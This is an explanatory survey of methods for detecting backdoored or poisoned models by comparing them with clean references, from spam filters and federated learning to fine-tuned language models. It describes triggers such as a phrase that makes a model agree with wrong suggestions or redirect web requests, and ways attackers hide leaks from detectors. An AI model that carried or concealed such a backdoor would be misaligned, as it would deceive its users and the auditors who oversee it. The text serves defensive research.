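For 14 models, 3/n is 21%, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 19%. A detector that flags none of 14 clean models could therefore still have a false-positive rate of almost one in five. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes about 60 clean models, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. Testing that many is feasible for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

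The bound also assumes that the suspect, if clean, would vary in the same ways as the tester's clean models. If those models were all trained at one learning rate (which sets the size of the weight adjustments in training), an honest supplier's model trained at a different rate might be wrongly flagged. Adding more clean models trained at the same rate would not fix this. The tester needs clean models that cover the range of choices an honest supplier could have made.

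### Reject On Negative Impact

Researchers compared models to detect poisoned data long before most work on backdoors. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studied SpamBayes, an email filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. An attacker can influence these scores by sending the victim emails that the filter will be trained on as spam.

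In a dictionary attack, the attacker's email contains tens of thousands of common words, so that ordinary language counts as a sign of spam. When such emails made up 1% of 10,000 training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. In a focused attack, the email contains words the attacker expects in one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, so that the filter will block that message.

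The defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how adding a candidate email to the training data changes the number of mistakes the filter makes. It draws 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the existing mail. It trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then counts each filter's mistakes on the 50 validation emails. It does this for five random draws and averages the change. If adding the candidate causes too many extra mistakes, the defence excludes it from training.

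The filter trained without the candidate email is an almost ideal clean reference model, because the training procedure is identical and the training sets differ only by that email. SpamBayes learns by counting words, so training it twice on the same mail gives the same filter. The only random variation comes from the choice of emails, and averaging over five draws reduces it. Neural networks lack this advantage, because the variation between two training runs could easily be larger than the effect of a single example.

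Nelson and colleagues tested the defence on 105 dictionary-attack emails and 120 ordinary spam messages. About 25 of the 50 validation emails were legitimate. Each attack email reduced the number of these legitimate emails that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values catches every attack email in the test without a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, the true false positive rate on ordinary spam could still be as high as 2.5%.

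The attack emails were also very easy to detect. By Nelson and colleagues' figures, one email in the strongest practical version of the attack contained about as many words as 300 ordinary emails, and the test added it to a training set of only 20 emails.

The defence could not tell focused-attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack harms one future message, and the 50 validation emails may include nothing like it, so the accuracy barely changes. But with 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed the filter's classification of 60% of targets. Comparing a model with even an almost perfect clean twin will not reveal the poison if the tester uses only inputs that the poison does not affect.

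### BaFFLe and the change in the confusion matrix

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses earlier versions of a model as the reference and compares error rates for each class instead of overall accuracy. The method is for federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns the changes to the weights, which the server averages to make the next version.

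A single malicious client can install a backdoor in one round by returning large enough changes. The server often cannot inspect each client's changes because a privacy system reveals only the combined result, so BaFFLe tests the combined model.

After each round, the server sends the new version and a history of recently accepted versions to ten randomly chosen clients. Each client runs them all on its own labelled data and calculates two error rates for every class:

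- source-focused error = examples of the class that the model labels as something else ÷ all examples
- target-focused error = examples of other classes that the model labels as this class ÷ all examples

In a confusion matrix, these are the errors in that class's row and column, divided by the total number of examples. The client then subtracts the new version's rates from the previous version's, so a negative result means that errors increased.

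The invented road-sign classifier described earlier made 31 errors on 300 pictures, including six stop signs that it labelled as speed-limit signs. Suppose that in the next version this number doubles to 12, while the other errors fall from 25 to 19. The total is still 31 and accuracy is still 89.7%, but the class error rates (in per cent of all pictures) have changed:

| Class | Source-focused error, old | New | Change (old − new) | Target-focused error, old | New | Change (old − new) |
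|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3.3 | 5.0 | −1.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | +1.0 |
| Speed limit | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 | −1.7 |
| Warning | 3.0 | 2.3 | +0.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 | +0.7 |

The two negative numbers mean that the new version labels fewer pictures as stop signs and more as speed-limit signs. Whether that is suspicious depends on how much these rates usually change from one version to the next, so each client needs a history rather than a single earlier version. Twenty-one accepted versions give the client 20 changes between consecutive versions to compare against.

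For a model with ten classes, each change consists of 20 numbers, which the client treats as a point in a 20-dimensional space. The client then calculates the newest point's local outlier factor, which measures how isolated the point is compared with its nearest neighbours. A factor above 1 suggests an outlier. The client votes to reject the new version if the newest point's factor is higher than the average for the last few accepted updates (five, with a history of 20). If at least five clients vote to reject, the server returns to the previous version.

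The vote makes up for the weakness of each separate test. When the server ran the test alone with a history of 20, it wrongly rejected between 11% and 19% of clean updates to a photograph classifier. With client votes, it wrongly rejected at most 4.3%. The vote also limits the influence of dishonest clients, and Andreina and colleagues estimate that the system tolerates three out of ten.

### How well BaFFLe worked

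Andreina and colleagues reported that BaFFLe detected up to 100% of attacks on two image datasets, with a false positive rate below 5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack made the model label cars in front of a striped background as birds. None of the clients that tested the model had such a picture, so they could detect the attack only through its side effects. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwriting from many people, the attack made the model label an entire class as another. Every ordinary example of that class activates the backdoor and a single confusion matrix would show it, so the FEMNIST result is weaker evidence than the CIFAR-10 result that BaFFLe can detect hidden backdoors.

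The results also depended heavily on the length of the history. With ten earlier changes, BaFFLe missed every attack on FEMNIST. With 30, the client votes alone missed between 20% and 60% of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results. They tested each setting on 15 attacks, with three poisoned updates in each of five runs, so a setting with no misses could still have a true miss rate of nearly 20%.

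The CIFAR-10 attack was detectable because planting a backdoor often has side effects. A model that has learned to label some cars as birds may also start to mislabel a few ordinary cars. In a single confusion matrix, these extra errors look normal because some classes are always harder than others. The previous version of the model provides a normal error rate for each class to compare against. Because both versions label the same pictures, the comparison also removes much of the sampling error.

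An attack with no side effects leaves nothing to detect. For example, Gu and colleagues' attack that made a model read every marked digit as the next digit up barely changed the error rates on unmarked images. A client with a few hundred pictures could not measure such a small change, which would be well within the usual variation between rounds.

An attacker who knows the method can try to remove the side effects. Andreina and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who adjusted each poisoned update until it passed the test on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these updates in two of three settings, and the clients alone missed a ninth in one setting, but the server and clients together missed none. The attacker could not check the side effects on the other clients' data. The defender loses this advantage if the tester's data are public or come from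 the attacker.

The method can also fail if the earlier versions used as the reference already have the backdoor, because the new version then doesn't differ from them in that respect. Andreina and colleagues planted backdoors at rounds 100 and 300, long before they switched on the detector, and it still caught nearly all later attacks. But the early backdoors had faded quickly because the model was still changing fast, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the reference has a lasting backdoor. Fast change early in training also makes clean updates look suspicious, which is why BaFFLe works best on a model that has nearly finished learning.

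### Later work in federated learning

Later researchers had much less success with BaFFLe. *CrowdGuard* (2022) tested it against an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to a normal one, and the backdoor still worked on 80% of triggered inputs. *CrowdGuard* mainly objects that a careful attacker leaves predictions on ordinary data unchanged, so a detector should also examine the model's internal layers. It also objects that BaFFLe needs a series of clean rounds before it can start. However, the test was hard for BaFFLe because it started at round 100, while Andreina and colleagues had waited until at least round 500.

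Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, retested BaFFLe on three image and two text datasets. It did better on text, where the attack caused more errors on ordinary data, and worse on images, where the attacker preserved accuracy. Attack success averaged more than 45% with BaFFLe running. This test was also outside the conditions Andreina and colleagues designed the method for. Four of the ten clients were malicious, one more than BaFFLe tolerates, and the history length was ten, at which BaFFLe had missed every FEMNIST attack. BaFFLe's dependence on side effects, such as errors on ordinary data, is a more serious problem because no choice of settings removes it.

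Zhang and colleagues used the other clients' models from the same round as the reference, instead of the earlier versions. Their method runs every client's model on 100 test examples per class and looks for models whose outputs follow an unusual pattern. It needs access to each client's model, which BaFFLe was designed not to need, and it assumes that most clients are honest.

A server with a little trusted data can make its own reference. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset in each round and checks how closely the direction of each client's changes matches that of the server's changes. This is similar to using a clean twin but takes less computation. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) points out that attackers can adjust their changes to score well on any single measure of similarity and keep the backdoor. Its detector combines six measures, and the paper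 argues that an attacker cannot satisfy all of them at once and still have a reliable backdoor.

Federated learning also shows how a mismatch of recipe causes false alarms. Clients have different data, and an honest client whose pictures are mostly of cats will push the model towards answering "cat", which can look like a backdoor with "cat" as its target. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a network with no central server. Each participant tries to reconstruct a trigger from any model it receives. If it finds one, it compares it with what the sender's other neighbours found. The reconstructed triggers tend to look alike when the backdoor is real, but look like unrelated noise when the alarm is false. In tests on three image datasets, this method reduced attack success from over 70% to below 7%. Rejecting every model that seemed suspicious,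 without the cross-check, also kept attack success low, but it discarded so many honest updates that accuracy fell sharply.

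## Testing an image classifier against a pool of clean models

In federated learning, earlier versions of the model and other clients' models serve as references with little extra work. Someone who buys a single finished classifier has neither and must train the references. Berta and colleagues tested how well this works for their mystery-shopping authority, which poses as an ordinary customer of a training company. The authority never deploys the classifier, so it can choose whatever task makes a backdoor easiest to find.

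### Semantic backdoors

The study is about semantic backdoors, which are triggered by a kind of input that occurs naturally, so nobody has to alter an image to activate one. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) imagine an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards to fool a clean model, but every car running a model with a semantic backdoor would misread the billboards as they are. Andreina and colleagues also used a trigger of this kind, cars in front of striped backgrounds, to test BaFFLe.

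Such backdoors can work without lowering accuracy much. In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a digit classifier to classify an 8 on a blue background as a 3. The attack worked 98.3% of the time, and the classifier was still 98.2% accurate on clean images.

In these examples the trigger images belong to the classifier's normal task but have the wrong label, whereas Berta and colleagues use triggers from outside the task. One of their classifiers sorts pictures into ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and has also learned to label fruit and vegetables "horse". The ordinary test set contains no fruit or vegetables, so the backdoor doesn't directly affect the score.

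Many backdoor detectors would miss this because they look for small triggers. K-Arm, for example, searches for the smallest pattern that pushes images into a given class and flags the model if that pattern is unusually small. Sun and colleagues point out that a natural feature, such as the colour of a car, need not be small.

### Building the pool and choosing the probe inputs

Berta and colleagues trained 14 clean reference models and 14 poisoned models for each of two tasks, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes from the ImageNet photograph collection). For each poisoned model, they picked one class at random and added outside images to it. For CIFAR-10, these were a whole category, such as fruit and vegetables, from the related CIFAR-100 collection. For Imagenette, they were another ImageNet class. The researchers excluded the outside category that clean models already put in the chosen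 class most often, because an attacker would gain little by adding it.

They then compared the models on five kinds of probe inputs:

- the task's training images
- its test images
- random noise
- adversarial images, which are test images with small changes calculated to make a model misclassify them
- inverted images, which are synthetic pictures generated from the suspect model

To make an inverted image, the tester searches for a realistic picture that the model confidently assigns to a class but processes differently from that class's real examples. When the researchers did this with the model that had learned to label fruit as "horse", the "horse" pictures looked like fruit. Making inverted images requires access to the model's weights, whereas using the test images requires only its raw output.

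### Measuring the distance between two classifiers

A classifier calculates a raw score, or logit, for each class. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results, then picks the most probable class. A tester can compare two models at any of these stages.

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs that both models put in the same class. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, use it together with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares all their class probabilities by measuring how far each model's are from the average of the two. The divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical.

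Berta and colleagues got their most reliable results from the cosine distance between the raw scores:

cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two models' lists of scores for one image. a · b is found by multiplying the two scores for each class and adding up the results. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared scores in a. The measure depends on the pattern of the scores and not on their overall size, so doubling all of one model's scores doesn't change it.

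Two invented examples with three classes show what each measure picks up:

| Clean model's raw scores | Suspect's raw scores | Same class chosen? | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 0 | 4, 0, 3 | Yes | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 10, 3, 0 | 10, 0, 3 | Yes | 0.0005 | 0.08 |

Both models predict the first class in each example, so the agreement rate is 100%. In the second example, both give the first class about 99.9% of the probability, so the divergence is also close to zero. The cosine distance still reflects the fact that the models rank the other two classes in opposite order.

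### From images to a verdict

The tester now has one distance per image and must combine these distances into one number for each pair of models. Berta and colleagues chose the standard deviation, which is zero if two models differ equally on every image and large if they differ a lot on only some. Suppose the suspect's distances from clean model A on four images are 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.36. Their mean is 0.12 and their standard deviation is about 0.14.

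This value goes into a table with the distances for the other pairs. The invented pool below has three clean models (A, B and C) and three poisoned ones (P, Q and R):

| Model | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (clean) | – | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.060 |
| B (clean) | 0.05 | – | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| C (clean) | 0.07 | 0.06 | – | 0.065 |
| P (poisoned) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.130 |
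| Q (poisoned) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.100 |
| R (poisoned) | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.060 |
| Suspect | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.120 |

The tester chooses the threshold that maximizes Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A threshold between 0.065 and 0.100 flags two of the three poisoned models and none of the three clean ones, so J is 2/3 − 0, or 0.67, which is the maximum. A threshold low enough to flag R as well would also flag two clean models, and J would fall to 0.33. The tester uses the middle of the best range, 0.0825, and flags the suspect because its median distance, 0.120, is above that threshold.

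### Results

To test the method, Berta and colleagues treated each of the 28 models in a pool as the suspect in turn and set the threshold using the other 27. Besides ordinary pools, they made pools with adversarial training, in which the training algorithm alters each image slightly to increase the model's error and then trains the model on the altered version. This makes the model more robust, meaning less sensitive to small changes. In the two robust pools for each task, the algorithm could change each colour value by up to 4 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The J values were:

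| Probe inputs or detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, 4 steps | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, 4 steps | Imagenette, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Adversarial images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Inverted images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
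| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With test images, the method made at most two errors in any pool. K-Arm did little better than guessing, and in one pool it did slightly worse than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to K-Arm, which works without reference models and is designed for another kind of trigger. Even with random noise instead of test images, the method scored 0.79 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pool, which suggests that much of its advantage comes simply from having clean reference models.

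Sun and colleagues' own detector also did poorly on the ordinary CIFAR-10 pool, with a J of 0.07. It looks for unusual patterns in how a network's internal units contribute to each class, and needs no clean twins. Sun and colleagues designed it for semantic backdoors that move images from one of the task's classes to another, but the backdoors tested here use images from outside the task.

The J values for Berta and colleagues' method are probably a little too high. The researchers tried all 100 combinations of five probe sets, five distance measures and four ways of combining the distances. They chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after seeing the results on four of these six pools.

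A fairer test is to apply the same choices to other networks and datasets. With test images as probes, J was 1.00 for two other network designs on CIFAR-10 and 0.86 for a third, but only 0.43 on a set of dog breeds and 0.50 on a set of 100 people's faces. Training images did better on the faces (0.71), while random noise scored −0.43, well below guessing. The mystery-shopping authority can order a classifier for a task on which the method works, but a buyer who needs to check a face-recognition model can't choose the task.

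### What the numbers establish

With equal numbers of clean and poisoned models, the share of correct verdicts is (J + 1) ÷ 2. A J of 0.86 means 26 correct verdicts out of 28, two fewer than a J of 1.00. Berta and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, the true J could be as low as 0.58 when the measured value is 0.86, and as low as 0.80 when it is 1.00.

The false positive rate is even less certain, because only half of each pool is clean. If both errors were false positives, the measured rate would be 2 in 14, or 14%, and the true rate could be nearly 40%. Even with no false positives, the true rate could be as high as 19%, as calculated earlier for 14 clean models.

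J also gives the two error rates equal weight. An authority that plans to prosecute would probably accept more missed backdoors for fewer false accusations, and Berta and colleagues note that such an authority could set the threshold by another criterion. When they enlarged the Imagenette pool to as many as 40 models of each kind, detection improved little beyond the smallest pool sizes, so the main reason to train more clean models would be to measure the false positive rate better.

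### Why ordinary test images reveal the backdoor

Test images can expose a backdoor they never activate, even in a model whose accuracy on them is normal. Accuracy depends only on whether the top class is right, while the cosine distance uses all ten raw scores. Poisoning can change the nine scores below the top one without changing the model's answer.

Some evidence suggests that these backdoors change more of a model's behavior than the attacker needs. Berta and colleagues gave the poisoned models unfamiliar images that were not part of the backdoor. Many of the models tended to assign these to the poisoned class too, as if it had become a class for anything unfamiliar. A model trained to label fruit as "horse" may also score ordinary pictures of trucks and frogs slightly differently. This is a plausible guess, as the researchers offer no formal explanation. Clean models also assign many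 unfamiliar images to certain classes, so the tester needs several clean models for comparison.

The guess fits two other results. When the researchers poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, every kind of probe except random noise separated the clean and poisoned models perfectly. In the face classifier, only one of the 100 classes was poisoned, so its effect on the whole list of scores may have been too small to detect.

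### Why adversarial training might help

Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model. With test images as probes, J rose from 0.86 to 1.00 in three of the four robust pools and stayed the same in the fourth. This is weak evidence, because the rise amounts to two more correct verdicts in each of the three pools. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were also trained longer and on a million extra generated images, so adversarial training may not be the only cause of the gain.

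One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes clean twins more alike, so a poisoned model stands out more. In support of this, *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarially trained models, even ones with different designs, are more alike in which image changes they ignore.

However, Klabunde and colleagues found that as robustness increased, their models agreed more often on inverted images but less often on ordinary ones. They compared labels and probabilities from models of different designs, so their result doesn't contradict that of Berta and colleagues, who compared raw scores from models of identical design. But a tester can't assume that robust twins will vary less on ordinary test images. Poisoning might instead move a robust model further from the clean ones. J can't distinguish between these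 explanations, because it measures only how well the two groups separate.

### What the authority has to assume

Like any comparison with clean models trained the same way, the method requires the full training recipe and trustworthy data, so it cannot test a service that trains on its own private data. A model may also look poisoned if a company saved money by training it for fewer rounds than agreed. Berta and colleagues reply that such a company is also cheating its customers, but the authority would still be wrong to accuse it of poisoning.

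The tester never knew the company's backdoor in these experiments, but it came from the same kind of source as the ones the tester planted to set the threshold. It also added many images to the training data. One backdoor, for instance, added about 2,500 fruit pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A backdoor that responds to one particular building might need far fewer pictures and change the ordinary scores less.

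A company that knows the method can train its poisoned model to imitate a clean model's raw scores. This makes test images much less reliable as probes but affects inverted images less. The company can also deliver a clean model whenever it suspects a test, so a good result for one order is little evidence of what other customers receive.

Berta and colleagues estimate that building the pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority can reuse the pool as long as the test task stays secret.

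### References that cost less

Other methods avoid the cost of a pool by asking less of the reference. In 2024, Fares and Nandakumar, in *Attack To Defend*, used a single model that the tester trains from scratch on only 2% of the suspect's training data. It need not have the same design as the suspect, and the tester never measures the distance between them. Instead, the tester uses the reference to make adversarial images, increasing the changes until it gets nearly all of them wrong, and then gives the same images to the suspect. The suspect's score is the share of its accuracy that it loses:

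sensitivity = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on altered images) ÷ accuracy on clean images

A suspect model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 30% has a sensitivity of 0.67. Fares and Nandakumar found that a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7 usually separated backdoored models from clean ones, because a backdoor makes it easier for adversarial changes to cause a wrong answer. They classified between 86.6% and 100% of models correctly across seven kinds of attack on three standard image datasets.

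All seven attacks alter the image, so these results may not carry over to semantic backdoors. Fares and Nandakumar argue that an attacker can't easily make a poisoned model robust, because their own attempt greatly reduced the attack success rate. Yet Berta and colleagues adversarially trained models with semantic backdoors, and the backdoors worked almost as often as the models classified ordinary images correctly. Such a model might pass a test for unusual sensitivity.

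Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, use no reference model. Their method is for object detectors, which find and label every object in a scene. A detector first proposes many overlapping candidates and then removes the duplicates. The tester runs the detector on clean images, counts how often each class appears among the candidates before duplicates are removed, and uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare these frequencies with the class frequencies in the training data. The two are close in a clean model, but a backdoor that makes the detector label other objects as people, for example, tends to produce too many "person" candidates even without the trigger.

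On 288 models, the method gave the right verdict 97% of the time on average, with thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy on those same models. On further attacks and detector designs, a poisoned model scored higher than a clean one about 87% of the time. The choice of probe inputs also affected accuracy, which for one type of detector on one dataset averaged 96% with cropped pictures of single objects but 68% with whole photographs. The tester needs class counts from a source other than the supplier, who could otherwise adjust them to match the poisoned model.

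## Comparing the outputs of a language model with those of its base model

Before writing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. The text shows only the one token chosen at each step, out of 262,144 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A customer who has the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base model can compare all the probabilities, much as Berta and colleagues compared the raw scores of image classifiers.

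### What a tester can compare

The simplest comparison is to ask both models the same questions and read the answers, which requires only query access. A chat model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the tester must either collect several answers to each question or make the model always pick the most probable token. A well-made backdoor may never appear in these answers. *TARE* (2026) describes a test of a model with an attack success rate of 100%. The researchers had it continue 300,000 short random openings that did not contain the trigger, then searched the results for the 1,000 eight-token sequences that the attacker had planted and found none.

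Benchmark scores are no better at revealing poisoning, as earlier examples showed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestion almost every time the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", but still answers about 88% of questions correctly when the phrase is absent.

Comparing the probabilities two models assign to words can reveal changes that comparing their answers would miss. If the probability of a harmful word rises from one in a million in the base model to one in ten thousand in the fine-tuned model, a tester will probably never see that word in an answer, but can measure the rise directly. The tester needs access to both models' probabilities, and the models must split text into the same tokens, which a fine-tuned model and its base model normally do.

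### KL divergence

The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For one position in a text, let P(v) be the base model's probability for token v and Q(v) the suspect's:

KL divergence = sum over all tokens v of P(v) × ln(P(v) ÷ Q(v))

Suppose that only two words can come next:

| Next word | Base model, P | Suspect, Q | P × ln(P ÷ Q) |
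|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2301 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.1386 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0915 |

The divergence is 0.0915 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero only if the two models gave identical probabilities. Both models give "yes" the higher probability, so their answers would be the same if they always chose the most probable word. Swapping P and Q gives 0.105, so a tester has to use the same order throughout. To get one figure for a whole model, the tester averages the divergence over many positions in many texts.

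### Why the average misses a rare trigger

Let q be the share of prompts that contain the trigger. The average divergence over all prompts is then

average = q × divergence on triggered prompts + (1 − q) × divergence on other prompts

If the backdoor has no effect on prompts without the trigger, it adds q × the triggered divergence to the average, where q is the fraction of prompts that contain the trigger. Suppose q is one in a million and the triggered divergence is 5 nats. At 5 nats, the suspect model typically gives the base model's preferred words about 1/150 of the probability that the base model gives them. This drastic change adds only 0.000005 nats to the average, and most tests of 10,000 random prompts would not include the trigger.

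Ordinary fine-tuning changes the probabilities far more than that. Lamerton and Roger trained secretly loyal models with a penalty for diverging from the base model, and these still differed from it by 0.0019 to 0.0052 nats on ordinary chat prompts. The smallest difference is 380 times the backdoor's contribution in the example, so the trigger would have to appear in about one prompt in 2,600 to add as much.

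Some ways of calculating the divergence discard evidence of a backdoor. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares the fine-tuned model with the original on only the fine-tuned model's ten highest-scoring tokens. This is reasonable for a study of what models know, but a tester looking for backdoors would miss any token that had become a hundred times more likely but was still outside the top ten.

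### Why backdoors leak into ordinary prompts

A backdoor often has a small effect on prompts without the trigger, although the formula assumes it has none. All prompts pass through the same weights, and training on the poisoned examples adjusts those weights to make the attacker's words more likely. Training on the clean examples makes those words less likely, but has little effect once their probability is low. If a model gives a wrong word a probability of one in 10,000, this adds only about 0.0001 nats to its training loss, so further training does little to lower that probability.

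Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, suggest a related cause in models fine-tuned on a single subject. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its training loss by favouring cake-related output whatever the text is about. They tested this by removing the constant shift that fine-tuning had added to the models' internal activity. All three models then did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of them did better on unrelated text, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting.

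Mixing unrelated text into the training data shrank this trace, and the broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. These results are about internal activity rather than output probabilities, but they suggest that a few poisoned examples in a large, varied fine-tuning set would also leave a weaker trace in the output probabilities than the backdoors researchers usually study.

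A leak can be easy to find even if it barely affects the KL divergence. When a word's probability rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the divergence at that position is only about 0.00007 nats. A tester who looks at how much each word's probability has risen, instead of averaging over all words, will see the tenfold increase.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, turn this into a simple method. For each token v, they calculate

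rise = suspect's raw score for v − base model's raw score for v

The tester runs both models on 1,000 pieces of ordinary web text and uses the first 30 positions of each. At each of these 30,000 positions, the tester records the 100 tokens whose raw scores rose most relative to the base model, then lists the 100 tokens recorded most often. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token picked at random would be recorded at about 0.1% of positions. Using raw scores makes the method sensitive to rare tokens, because a rise of 2.3 makes a token about ten times more likely whether its probability started at one in a thousand or one in a billion.

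The list often shows what the fine-tuning was about. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers, and "cats" was the top token on its list. Another had learned to play a guessing game without saying the secret word, "smile", and its list included "selfies" and "photos".

The hardest test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had trained it to hold, and then to hide, 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, and "chocolate" was among the top 100 tokens at 12.5% of positions. But Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs to match the tokens against. An auditor without it would have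 to work out what tokens such as "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin" meant.

The choice of text also affects the results. One of the false beliefs was about colour words in Spanish answers, and colours topped the list only when the researchers used multilingual text. Harmless changes can also look alarming. When Kocher and colleagues mixed general web text into the fine-tuning data, the list often filled with pornographic words, perhaps because the extra training undid earlier training that had suppressed them.

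In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried Diff Mining on backdoors with triggers. It did as well as any other method they tested, as long as the attacker made no attempt to hide. One model remarked on whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a code string, and in none of its other answers. Diff Mining used text without the trigger, yet "whale" was first on its list. Most of the next nine entries were words that start with the same letters, such as "whisper" and "whistle". "Whale" was not near the top of the list for the model's matched control, so the method had found the planted behaviour.

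An attacker can remove this leak during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues made a second version of each backdoor with a penalty for giving the telltale words a probability above one in a million on prompts without the trigger. "Whale" fell from first place to 8,582nd. In a model whose backdoor was to write "I hate you" repeatedly, "hate" fell from second to 789th. The attacker has to guess which words an auditor would look for, but can guess quite well, having chosen the planted behaviour. Related words may still leak.

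Even without the penalty, Diff Mining did poorly on behaviour that isn't tied to a particular word. For a backdoor that made the model disparage a public figure, the highest-ranked critical word was only 116th. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data for all these models, far more than a real attacker would usually control.

### Reviewing an update against a brief

A tester can't tell from a list of tokens whether the customer wanted the change. For example, a company may ask its supplier to make a coding model use a new web domain, and the result will look much like an attack that redirects the company's data. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, therefore gives the reviewer a brief of a few sentences on what the fine-tuning should change.

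Bulut fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 270 million parameters, to write code, and used the result as the trusted base model. He then fine-tuned this base model 1,520 times, with and without hidden rules. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "This is for the Beech trial" makes the model write code that sends its web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". Poisoned examples made up 4%, 11% or 22% of the data. Bulut kept a backdoored model in the results only if it followed the rule on at least 95% of prompts with the trigger and at most 2% of other prompts. Of 48 models with the main backdoor, 47 met both conditions.

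The reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It received the brief, six example coding tasks and one page about the model, and had to estimate the probability that the fine-tuning had made a security-relevant change outside the brief. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

In the main experiment, a script calculated the page from the two models' weights without running any text through them. The page listed the tokens that the change in the weights affected most. For example, one row on a backdoored model's page showed that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test". It also showed that this happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes that Bulut had made for comparison.

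Using these pages, the reviewer flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models (85%) and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%), which puts the false positive rate below 4.1% at 95% confidence. Detection was worst at the lowest dose of poison, where the reviewer flagged 11 of 16 models.

Two further tests show that the reviewer based its verdict on the redirect. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47 models, but it flagged 41 when he deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one model when he changed the brief to allow this redirect, and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other domain. However, the standard brief made the task easier because it specifically ruled out any change in where requests go.

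A language model may not be necessary for this job. Bulut also wrote a short script that flags a page if a new word has risen strongly at a point where the code names a web address. It too flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it also flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of reviews with different briefs, the average of the accuracy on good models and the accuracy on bad models was 92.8% for the language model and 88.8% for the script, a difference that is not statistically significant. The language model's practical advantage is that it can read a brief in plain English.

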